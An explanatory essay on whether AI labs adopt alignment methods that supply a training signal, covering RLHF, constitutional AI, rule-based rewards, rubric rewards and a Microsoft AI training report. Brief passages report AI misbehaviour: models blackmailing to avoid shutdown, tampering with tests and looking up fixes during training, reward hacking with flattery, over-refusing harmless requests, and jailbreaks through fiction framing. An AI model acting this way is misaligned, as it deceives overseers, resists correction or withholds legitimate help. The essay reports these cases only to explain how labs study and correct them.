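# Do AI labs adopt the alignment methods that supply a training signal?

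## What does the training-signal hypothesis claim?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend without causing harm. Some of its methods are ways to train a model. Others are ways to find faults in a finished model, study its inner workings, or reason about how future systems might behave. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "labs"), use only some of these methods when they train the models they release.

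The training-signal hypothesis is one explanation of which alignment methods AI labs adopt. It holds that labs adopt a method when it gives them a training signal, meaning a number, gradient or label that a training run can use directly to update a model. On this view, labs don't adopt methods that only diagnose problems or develop theory.

### How labs train a language model

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training a model means changing its weights.

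Developers first pretrain a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. For text, the task is to predict the next token. The resulting "base model" holds a great deal of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

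Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. One technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write good answers to a set of prompts and developers train the model to reproduce them. As Lambert points out, the measure of error is the same as in pretraining. Developers leave the prompts out of it so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them.

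In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a score for it, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two techniques by the source of their training data. Fine-tuning uses expert-annotated pairs of prompts and answers, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own output.

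A computer can check the answer to a sum or test whether a program works. Answers to most requests can't be checked this way, so labs train a second model, the reward model, to score them. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. In the standard version, if the answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers answer 1 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. If answer 1 scores one point higher, that chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model of this kind scores highly.

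Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation until they are satisfied with the results.

### From a score to a change in the model

*Select and Improve* (2026) sets out compactly what each technique maximises:

$$\text{fine-tuning:}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\ \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

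Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is a reward of 0 or 1. Fine-tuning raises the probability of answers from a dataset, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the model's own answers.

A reward is only a number attached to a text. It carries no information about which weights to move, or in which direction. The gradient supplies that: for each weight, it gives the rate at which some quantity rises as the weight rises. The simplest update rule in Lambert's book multiplies the two together,

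$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the step size.

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, and can answer the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" with either "56" or "54". The probability of "56" is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so the model is equally likely to give either answer. At that point, the gradient of the log-probability of "56" is 0.5. If the model answers "56" and a checker returns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use in practice) raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of "56" from 0.50 to 0.62. A second correct answer raises the probability to 0.71.

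If the model had begun with "54", it would have learned nothing, because a reward of 0 makes the update zero. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the wrong answer counts as −0.5, and the weight still moves towards "56", this time to 0.25.

A real run repeats this over thousands or millions of batches, with refinements that keep the steps stable, but the toy version shows why a reward is convenient. The update rule can take $R$ from anything that returns a number for an answer, such as a calculator, a reward model, or another language model grading against a list of principles. Whoever supplies the number doesn't need a theory of why the answer is good or any knowledge of the weights. The update rule can't directly use a paper showing that models flatter their users, or an argument that a capable agent would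 resist being switched off. Somebody at the lab first has to work out what to do about the problem. This difference in labour is the intuition behind the hypothesis.

### Two claims and four outcomes

The hypothesis makes two claims, and both use the word "absorb". A lab has absorbed a method when it routinely uses the method to train the models it releases. A lab that has only published a method, tried it once, or used it for testing has not absorbed it.

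- **The sufficiency claim:** if a method supplies a training signal, labs absorb it.
- **The necessity claim:** if a method supplies no training signal, labs do not absorb it.

Either claim could be true without the other. Labs might adopt only methods that supply a training signal, yet still reject most such methods. Or they might adopt every method that supplies one, along with many that don't.

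| | Labs absorb the method | Labs do not absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| **It supplies a signal** | Fits the hypothesis | Counts against the sufficiency claim |
| **It supplies no signal** | Counts against the necessity claim | Fits the hypothesis |

The two cells that fit the hypothesis deserve unequal weight. Presumably most research never reaches a lab's production training, so we would find many neglected theory papers even if training signals made no difference to adoption. Those papers are informative only when compared with how often labs adopted methods that did supply a signal.

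The hypothesis is more useful to test as a tendency than as a strict law, because a single counterexample would refute either claim of a strict law, and that seems too easy a way to reject it. As a tendency, one claim can hold while the other mostly fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs absorb 10 of 50 methods that supply a signal and 1 of 50 that don't. The necessity claim then holds almost perfectly, and a signal makes absorption ten times as likely. But the sufficiency claim fails for 40 of the 50 methods with a signal, so anyone who used it to predict whether labs would absorb a particular one would mostly be wrong. A few well-documented cases can't establish rates like these, but they can show whether the exceptions have something in common, which would point to a better explanation.

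### A lab's strategy in its own words

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described OpenAI's alignment strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*. They summarized it as "engineering a scalable training signal for very smart AI systems". "Scalable" meant that the signal should stay reliable as tasks become too hard for people to judge.

The plan had three parts, connected by the problem of judging models' work. First, OpenAI would train models on human feedback, already the main technique for its deployed language models. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Leike, Schulman and Wu expected this to break down on tasks like finding every flaw in a large codebase. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear. So, second, OpenAI would train models to help people evaluate. In one experiment, people found 50%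 more flaws in a model's summaries when given the model's own critical comments on them. Third, OpenAI would train AI systems to do alignment research themselves, on the assumption that checking such research is easier than producing it.

In the list of limitations at the end, Leike, Schulman and Wu conceded that the plan underemphasised robustness (whether good behaviour survives unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and that OpenAI was underinvesting in both. They also said that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to engineering a training signal, though they thought such a signal would be necessary even then.

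This fits the hypothesis rather well, because a lab organised its research around the signal and neglected a field whose main product is findings. But it describes only one lab's research strategy, and Leike, Schulman and Wu were not proposing a theory of what labs adopt. They also used "necessary" in a different sense from the necessity claim. They meant that nobody could solve alignment without a good signal, which leaves open whether a lab would also adopt methods that supply none. Their admission about interpretability came with an invitation to apply for a job, so the neglect looks more like a shortage of staff than a policy of exclusion.

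By July 2023, OpenAI's plan included the neglected fields. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) still began with a training signal, but it then used robustness and automated interpretability for validation, by searching a trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. The preference for rewards has lasted. *Researcher, Alignment Science*, an OpenAI job advertisement online in June 2026, describes a team that mixes training and evaluation methods "with a focus on reinforcement learning". But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the ability to validate alignment techniques is arguably more important than the techniques themselves. A lab can evidently value work that yields no training signal, but this doesn't show whether it will use that work in training.

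### The danger of triviality

Pachocki also describes AI as, to a first approximation, the product of one simple optimisation step repeated many times. This is a problem for the hypothesis because anything that changes a model through training ultimately does so through a gradient, which could make the necessity claim true by definition.

Suppose interpretability researchers discover that a model has learned to flatter, and staff at the lab write a thousand blunt answers and fine-tune the model on them. A defender of the hypothesis could say that interpretability supplied a training signal, because those answers produced a gradient. By that reasoning, no method could enter training without a signal, because entering training is what counts as supplying one. The defender could also protect the sufficiency claim from counterexamples by saying, whenever labs drop a method that produced a reward,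 that the reward was never good enough to count.

The remedy is to classify each method by what it provided when its inventors proposed it, before looking at what labs did next. A method supplied a signal if it came with a score, a label or a loss function, even a noisy or expensive one. A finding, a concept or a warning does not count, even if somebody later built a reward out of it. In the flattery example, the staff created the labels after the researchers reported a finding. If labs routinely created their own labels from such findings, that would count against the necessity claim.

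The rule distinguishes between several things that people loosely call "input to training". A reward clearly supplies a signal, and so do answers for the model to imitate, though this is less obvious. In the toy model, fine-tuning on "56" as the correct answer moves the weight by 0.5, exactly as far as a reward of 1 did. Such answers work as labels, so a method that provides them supplies a signal without supplying a reward. Prompts alone do not supply a signal. A set of tricky situations for reinforcement learning determines where the reward will apply, but the reward itself has to come from somewhere else.

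The hypothesis can be read narrowly, so that only rewards count as a training signal, or more widely, so that labelled data counts too. A method that enters training as a set of example answers refutes the narrow version of the necessity claim but is consistent with the wider one.

Changing a prompt can alter a model's behaviour without any training. Adding "check your arithmetic" before the question may make the model answer "56" more often, even though its weights stay the same. Labs do this through the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If developers change the prompt during training, different answers may earn the reward and the final weights may differ, but the prompt still doesn't supply the score.

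Developers also use tests to choose between training recipes. Suppose a lab trains two copies of the toy model, with step sizes of 1 and 0.1, tests both on sums that it kept out of training, and keeps the better copy. The test result determines which copy the lab keeps, but it isn't used in either copy's update. According to Lambert, real teams often train with several step sizes and pick the saved version that does best on a held-out set of evaluations. One could call this a slow, crude form of training, and a recipe that developers adjust against the same test often enough will start to fit that test. For this reason, Anthropic researchers working on alignment failures in small models in 2026 kept some benchmarks for "hill-climbing" (repeated improvement against a known test) and held others out. Even so, a test result for a whole recipe doesn't identify which answer to make more likely,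 so a training run can't use it directly.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, described a fix that involved nearly all of these. The problem was agentic misalignment, which includes behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some supervised data, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, and the behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Automated auditing guided this kind of work. One model tries to get the target model to misbehave, and another judges the transcript.

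The judge's verdict is hard to classify as either a training signal or a test. It could be used directly as the reward $R$, but Leike describes it only as a metric. If it counts as a signal, it served as a metric when it could have served as a reward, which counts against the sufficiency claim. If it counts as a test, then a method without a signal helped decide what went into training, though strictly speaking Anthropic had not absorbed the method.

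## How can an outsider tell what a lab has absorbed?

Whether a lab has absorbed an alignment method depends on what happens in its training runs, which outsiders can't watch. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies can see their own fine-tuning data and algorithms. Everyone else has to infer this from the documents that labs choose to publish, and some kinds of document are much better evidence than others.

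### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest kind of evidence to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A full technical report | Which methods went into one model, and how they fitted together | Whether the lab trains its other models the same way |
| A system card | Which tests a lab ran on a released model, and the results | Which training methods produced those results |
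| A lab's statement that it uses a method in production | That the method is in use | How heavily the lab relies on it |
| A research paper by lab staff | That the method worked in an experiment | Whether anyone applied it to a released model |
| A count of publications | Which topics a lab publishes on | Almost everything about training |

The order is rough. A system card, which a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, concerns a real product, but most of it is about testing. A precise statement by an employee can therefore be better evidence about training than a vague card. Leike, for instance, named three kinds of training material when explaining how Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment, though such a list doesn't show which material mattered most.

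Research papers are easier to misread, because a method's inventors often work at the lab that would use it. They may have tested the method only on a small model, and the colleagues who train the lab's products may never have adopted it.

A lab's silence about a method is harder still to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance a lab uses a method, and that a lab using it would mention it 90% of the time in a full technical report but only 20% of the time if it publishes little beyond blog posts. If a full report doesn't mention the method, the chance that the lab uses it falls to about 9%. If a lab that publishes little doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to about 44%. Silence from such a lab is therefore hardly any evidence that it doesn't use the method.

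Labs are probably selective about what they keep secret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A lab has the same reason to hide a reward that makes its product better. If labs do hide such methods, outsiders will undercount the signals that labs have absorbed, and the sufficiency claim will look weaker than it should.

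### An open recipe

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) is a technical report of more than 100 pages on a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The developers did not train the model to imitate the outputs of other companies' models. This makes it a useful case, because a model trained to imitate another lab's outputs may inherit the effects of alignment methods that its own developers never used.

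The team used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. They then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals.

All three specialists learned through a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the earlier example of 7 × 8, subtracting a baseline allowed the model to learn from a wrong answer. GRPO gets its baseline by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each one with the rest:

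$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" that replaces the raw reward. Microsoft AI typically used groups of 128 answers. If 32 of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the team discarded problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 80% of the time.

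Training then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \min\Big(r_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the updated model with the model that wrote the answer: it is the probability that the first gives to token $t$, divided by the probability that the second gave it. The clip holds this ratio between two limits. Once a token in a good answer has become sufficiently more likely, the objective gives no further reason to raise its probability, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

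The team changed these limits. In their main settings, the ratio could initially range from 0.4 to 2.5, and a controller raised the upper limit whenever the model's word choices became too predictable. They also capped the ratio at 50 in the cases GRPO leaves unclipped, because those cases had sometimes made the gradient explode.

As with the simpler update rule in Lambert's book, nothing in this objective depends on where $R$ comes from.

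### Where the rewards come from

Microsoft AI names three typical sources: running code, asking an AI judge, and consulting a trained reward model.

In the software engineering tasks, the model edits a real code repository and a grader runs tests on the result. Tests for the reported bug must go from failing to passing, and tests that passed before must still pass. The team built 265,617 verified tasks, starting from 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub. Mathematics was simpler because a program or an AI judge could compare the model's final answer with a known one.

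The reward model learned only from human preference data. It takes several answers to a prompt together and predicts the score, from 1 to 5, that a person would give each. The reward is the model's estimated probability that an answer would get a 5. Scores for answers later in the list were noisier, so the team rotated the order so that each answer came first once.

AI judges grade answers against written instructions, often a rubric. The team says they can shape behaviour quickly with these judges, because changing a judge's instructions doesn't require collecting new human data and retraining the reward model. The team also used simple programs to check constraints such as a word limit, and found these programs less prone to reward hacking.

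Whatever the source of the task reward, the total reward has the same form:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{lang}}R_{\text{lang}} - w_{\text{len}}R_{\text{len}}$$

The language term starts at 1 and drops by 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought, down to a minimum of 0. The length term is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the share of attempts that solve the problem. The length penalty is therefore largest for long answers to easy problems. The team weighted the language term at 0.5 and the length term at 0.25, then dropped the length penalty in the last stage.

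For example, a correct answer with 20 non-English words and a quarter of the maximum length, on a problem the model solves half the time, gets a task reward of 1. The language term is 0.9 and adds 0.45. The length term is 0.125 and subtracts about 0.03, so the total is 1.42.

Even a complete formula doesn't show why a lab adopted each part of it. The team said it included the language term here to keep training stable. Mixed-language reasoning went along with growing mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model, and these eventually derailed training. An outsider who saw only the formula might take the term for a safety measure, because people can oversee a model's reasoning more easily if they can read it.

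### How safety enters the reward

Microsoft AI defines safety as giving helpful responses that comply with the company's policies. AI judges score each response for policy compliance, tone, and whether it engages with the request as much as it should. The engagement score penalises both refusing legitimate requests and helping with dangerous ones.

The compliance score acts as a gate. A response that fails it receives the minimum reward, however good it is in other ways, and a response that passes gets the usual weighted mixture. An audit suggested that simply adding these scores to the reward model's score would fail, because 87.8% of the responses that broke the safety policy still got 3 or more from the reward model. A well-written harmful answer could therefore have kept a positive total.

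The gate differs from a fixed penalty, which a good enough answer can outweigh. Suppose a lab scores quality from 0 to 5 and subtracts 2 for a policy violation. A harmful answer of quality 5 then scores 3 and beats a harmless answer of quality 2, but it would lose under the gate. For some other prompts, the team used a strict ranking, in which a less important reward counts only if every answer in the group ties on the more important one.

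Honesty has a separate reward, for which a judge compares the response with a reference answer and rates how confident it sounds. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, confident errors get the largest penalty, and declining to answer is neutral. Correct but hesitant answers get a reduced reward so that the model doesn't learn to hedge everything.

All of this fits the hypothesis well, but in an appendix the team describes a set of safety tests as the "primary mechanism" by which safety enters their process of improving the model. Each internal release candidate has to pass a threshold on these tests without doing worse than the last accepted version. The tests determine which training recipes the team keeps, as in the example of two toy models with different step sizes, but they don't supply a reward.

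### Which alignment ideas made it in

| Alignment idea | Role in MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human preferences | Reward |
| AI feedback based on written rubrics | Reward |
| Honesty about uncertainty | Reward |
| Instruction hierarchy, in which a platform's instructions outrank a user's | Training scenarios with conflicting instructions, scored by judges |
| Red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses | Source of training prompts and tests |
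| Monitoring for reward hacking | Way to find loopholes in training tasks |
| Safety tests | Condition for accepting a release candidate |
| Process rewards, a separate cost model, probes, training against scheming or resisting shutdown | None described |

Red teaming complicates the claim that labs adopt a method only if it supplies a training signal. In fifteen rounds of testing, red teamers at Microsoft AI tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each over several turns of conversation. They repeatedly got the model to produce self-harm content by presenting the request as fiction. The team built a set of prompts from this finding and used it in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Across the categories they had prioritised, attacks succeeded roughly 22% less often by the end. Red teaming shaped the training data even though the findings and prompts it supplied don't count as a training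 signal. But the team already had judges to score the responses, and the findings would have been harder to use without them.

Monitoring worked similarly. A language model reviewed attempts at the software tasks, and people checked the ones it flagged. They found that the model attempting the tasks had looked up the original fix online, searched the repository's history for it, and tampered with tests. The team then restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading. They could have used the monitor's verdict as a penalty in the reward, but they describe using it to repair the tasks.

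The last row of the table deserves some weight, because the team would probably have mentioned a process reward model or a probe in a recipe this detailed if it had used one. Some of the missing methods can supply a signal, so their absence is modest evidence against the sufficiency claim. The row doesn't show whether the team tried and rejected these methods or never considered them. The reason is clearer for structured tests for dangerous capabilities, which the team says were out of scope for the release.

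MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft AI's first in-house reasoning model, so its recipe shows what the lab did once. A lab has absorbed a method only if it uses the method routinely. But the team says it now uses the red teamers' list of attack patterns to guide data collection for later models, which is some evidence of routine use.

### What labs take from each other's recipes

A lab's technical reports also show some of what it has borrowed from others. Microsoft AI modelled its language reward on the one in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model described in 2025. It used separate upper and lower limits for clipping, following earlier work that included the 2025 report on Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. It also adopted a method from DeepSeek-V3.2, another 2025 model, that makes the updates ignore tokens the model had no chance of choosing when it wrote its answer.

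These are all ways to keep reinforcement learning stable, and labs evidently pick them up from one another quickly. DeepSeek's developers rejected process rewards for R1, and Microsoft AI's recipe doesn't include them either. The sources for the safety reward are older. The team cites a 2017 paper on constrained reinforcement learning for the gate and a 2022 paper on ranked objectives for the strict ordering. Such a citation is better evidence of adoption than the original paper, because it comes from people explaining how they trained an actual model. But it may credit only a general idea, and a simple gate is much cruder than the mathematics of constrained optimisation.

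### Why counting papers doesn't work

Few labs publish recipes this full, so an outsider might count their papers instead. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation.

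Labs may not have absorbed both kinds of work equally. An evaluation paper may never affect a training run, and an alignment paper may describe something the lab has used for years. The count also excludes system cards, which are better evidence about released models than most papers.

Comparisons between labs have further problems. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify them by title. The share about safety fell markedly at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. Another commenter objected that the labs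 rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction of their work is about safety. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which sorted 80 papers from the same three labs, avoids some of these problems by covering only safety research, but it is also limited to what the labs publish.

The data collected by Strauss and colleagues also seem to omit the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions and had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have added one paper to OpenAI's total, the same as including a paper whose method no lab ever used.

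## Which methods that supplied a reward became standard?

RLHF is the clearest support for the hypothesis that AI labs adopt alignment methods that supply a training signal. It began as a proposal for giving AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and it supplied a reward. Within five years, OpenAI was using it on its commercial language models. Most of the other methods in this section keep RLHF's reinforcement learning step but change where the reward comes from.

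### From video clips to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which would take people far too long to score in full. The researchers asked people to judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a second network to predict the reward for the rest.

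Contractors compared two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and usually chose between them in three to five seconds. The network predicted a reward for every step, and these rewards were added up to give each clip a score. The difference between the two scores was converted into a predicted chance that a person would prefer one clip to the other, using the same formula that reward models now use for pairs of answers. To allow for human error, the team assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance could not exceed 95%.

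The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour. The fresh comparisons helped stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward predictor. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Most of the robotics tasks and Atari games needed no more than five hours of their time, and the backflip took about an hour.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons by minimising

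$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of ranked answers, $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores apart 2.7 times as hard.

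In the last step, the team trained the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the fine-tuned model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, because a model that moves too far tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The third term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Without it, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests.

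Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 also received a carefully written prompt. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, but it was no less biased. The test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

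All this took few resources compared with pretraining. The final training runs used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining GPT-3, and OpenAI estimated that the human feedback took about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss of ability on other tasks an "alignment tax" (a safety tax, in the terms used here) and warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. On that view, supplying a reward isn't enough for a method to be adopted, and RLHF succeeded partly because its tax was low.

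### AI judges replace some of the people

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a language model's. The only human guidance on harm was a short list of written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic's team then fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both answers, along with one of 16 principles chosen at random, and picks the less harmful answer. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a reward model on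 the mixture. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

The probabilities determine how far apart the reward model should score two answers. If a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. When judges reasoned step by step before choosing, their probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. A probability of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore limited these probabilities to 40–60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41 points.

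Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human feedback about harm. Part of that advantage came from new instructions for the tests, which told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The older human data had rewarded evasive answers. Training for too long produced mild reward hacking, in which the model told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the hostile prompts.

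OpenAI's rule-based rewards leave less to the judge's discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

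$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The team fitted the weights $w_i$ to artificial examples with a known order, from a perfect refusal down to full compliance with a dangerous request.

As an invented example, suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the helpfulness model gives a compliant answer 2 points and any refusal −1. The rules add 2 for refusing, subtract 1 for being judgmental and subtract 3 for complying. A polite refusal then scores 1, a judgmental refusal 0 and the compliant answer −1, so both refusals now rank above the compliant answer. Mu and colleagues simply added the scores and relied on the fitted weights to get the order right, whereas Microsoft AI used a gate.

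The model trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The model trained on human data was very safe but quick to refuse harmless requests, and most of the gain over that model came from avoiding those refusals. The method depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader tested was right about 44% of the time and the largest 94%, so rewards of this kind would have been much less useful a few years earlier.

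### Rewards from policies and rubrics

In both of these methods, the model being trained sees only the results of the judging, not the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the safety policy itself. Staff put the relevant policy in the system prompt, have a reasoning model write answers that refer to it, and discard the poor ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining answers, so the model has to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with scores from a reward model that can read the policy. The method therefore supplies both example answers and a reward.

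OpenAI changed this reward for GPT-5. Its o3 model had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. It gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same information more bluntly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored the answer instead, using

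$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with $h=1$ and $s=0$ earns nothing. A flat refusal with $h=0.2$ and $s=1$ earns 0.2, and a safe overview with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns 0.6, so the model has a reason to help as far as the policy allows. This is a gradual version of Microsoft AI's gate, because a borderline answer loses only part of its reward.

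Yuan and colleagues trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the new reward was safer on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. They found a similar pattern when they compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

Rubrics extend the same idea beyond safety. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum:

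$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights can be set to add up to 1. For a request to summarise a contract, a rubric might give 0.5 for stating the end date, 0.3 for listing the fees and 0.2 for staying under 200 words. A longer summary that includes the date and the fees would earn 0.8. With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to the reward that labs use for mathematics. Rubrics can therefore provide an outcome reward for tasks with no single correct answer.

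Rubrics can also help where a correct answer exists, because a check of the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which a mixture of checkable rewards and rubrics did better than either alone.

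### Who uses these rewards

| Source of the reward | Number it produces | Documented use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Reward model's score | OpenAI's commercial models by 2022; Microsoft AI in 2026 | Company statement; full technical report |
| AI comparisons under a constitution | Reward model's score | Anthropic's research models in 2022 | Research paper |
| Rule-based rewards | Weighted sum added to a reward model's score | OpenAI, from GPT-4 onwards | Company statement |
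| Deliberative alignment | Score from a reward model that reads the policy | OpenAI's o-series | Company statement |
| Safe completions | Helpfulness multiplied by safety | GPT-5 | Paper by the lab's staff about a released model |
| Rubric graders | Weighted sum of criteria met | Microsoft AI in 2026 | Full technical report |

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, including for GPT-4o mini, and plans to continue. The research paper came out only in 2024, so an outsider who relied on papers would have missed at least several months of production use. Lilian Weng, one of the method's inventors, told VentureBeat for *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that it had changed greatly since OpenAI began exploring it while developing GPT-4.

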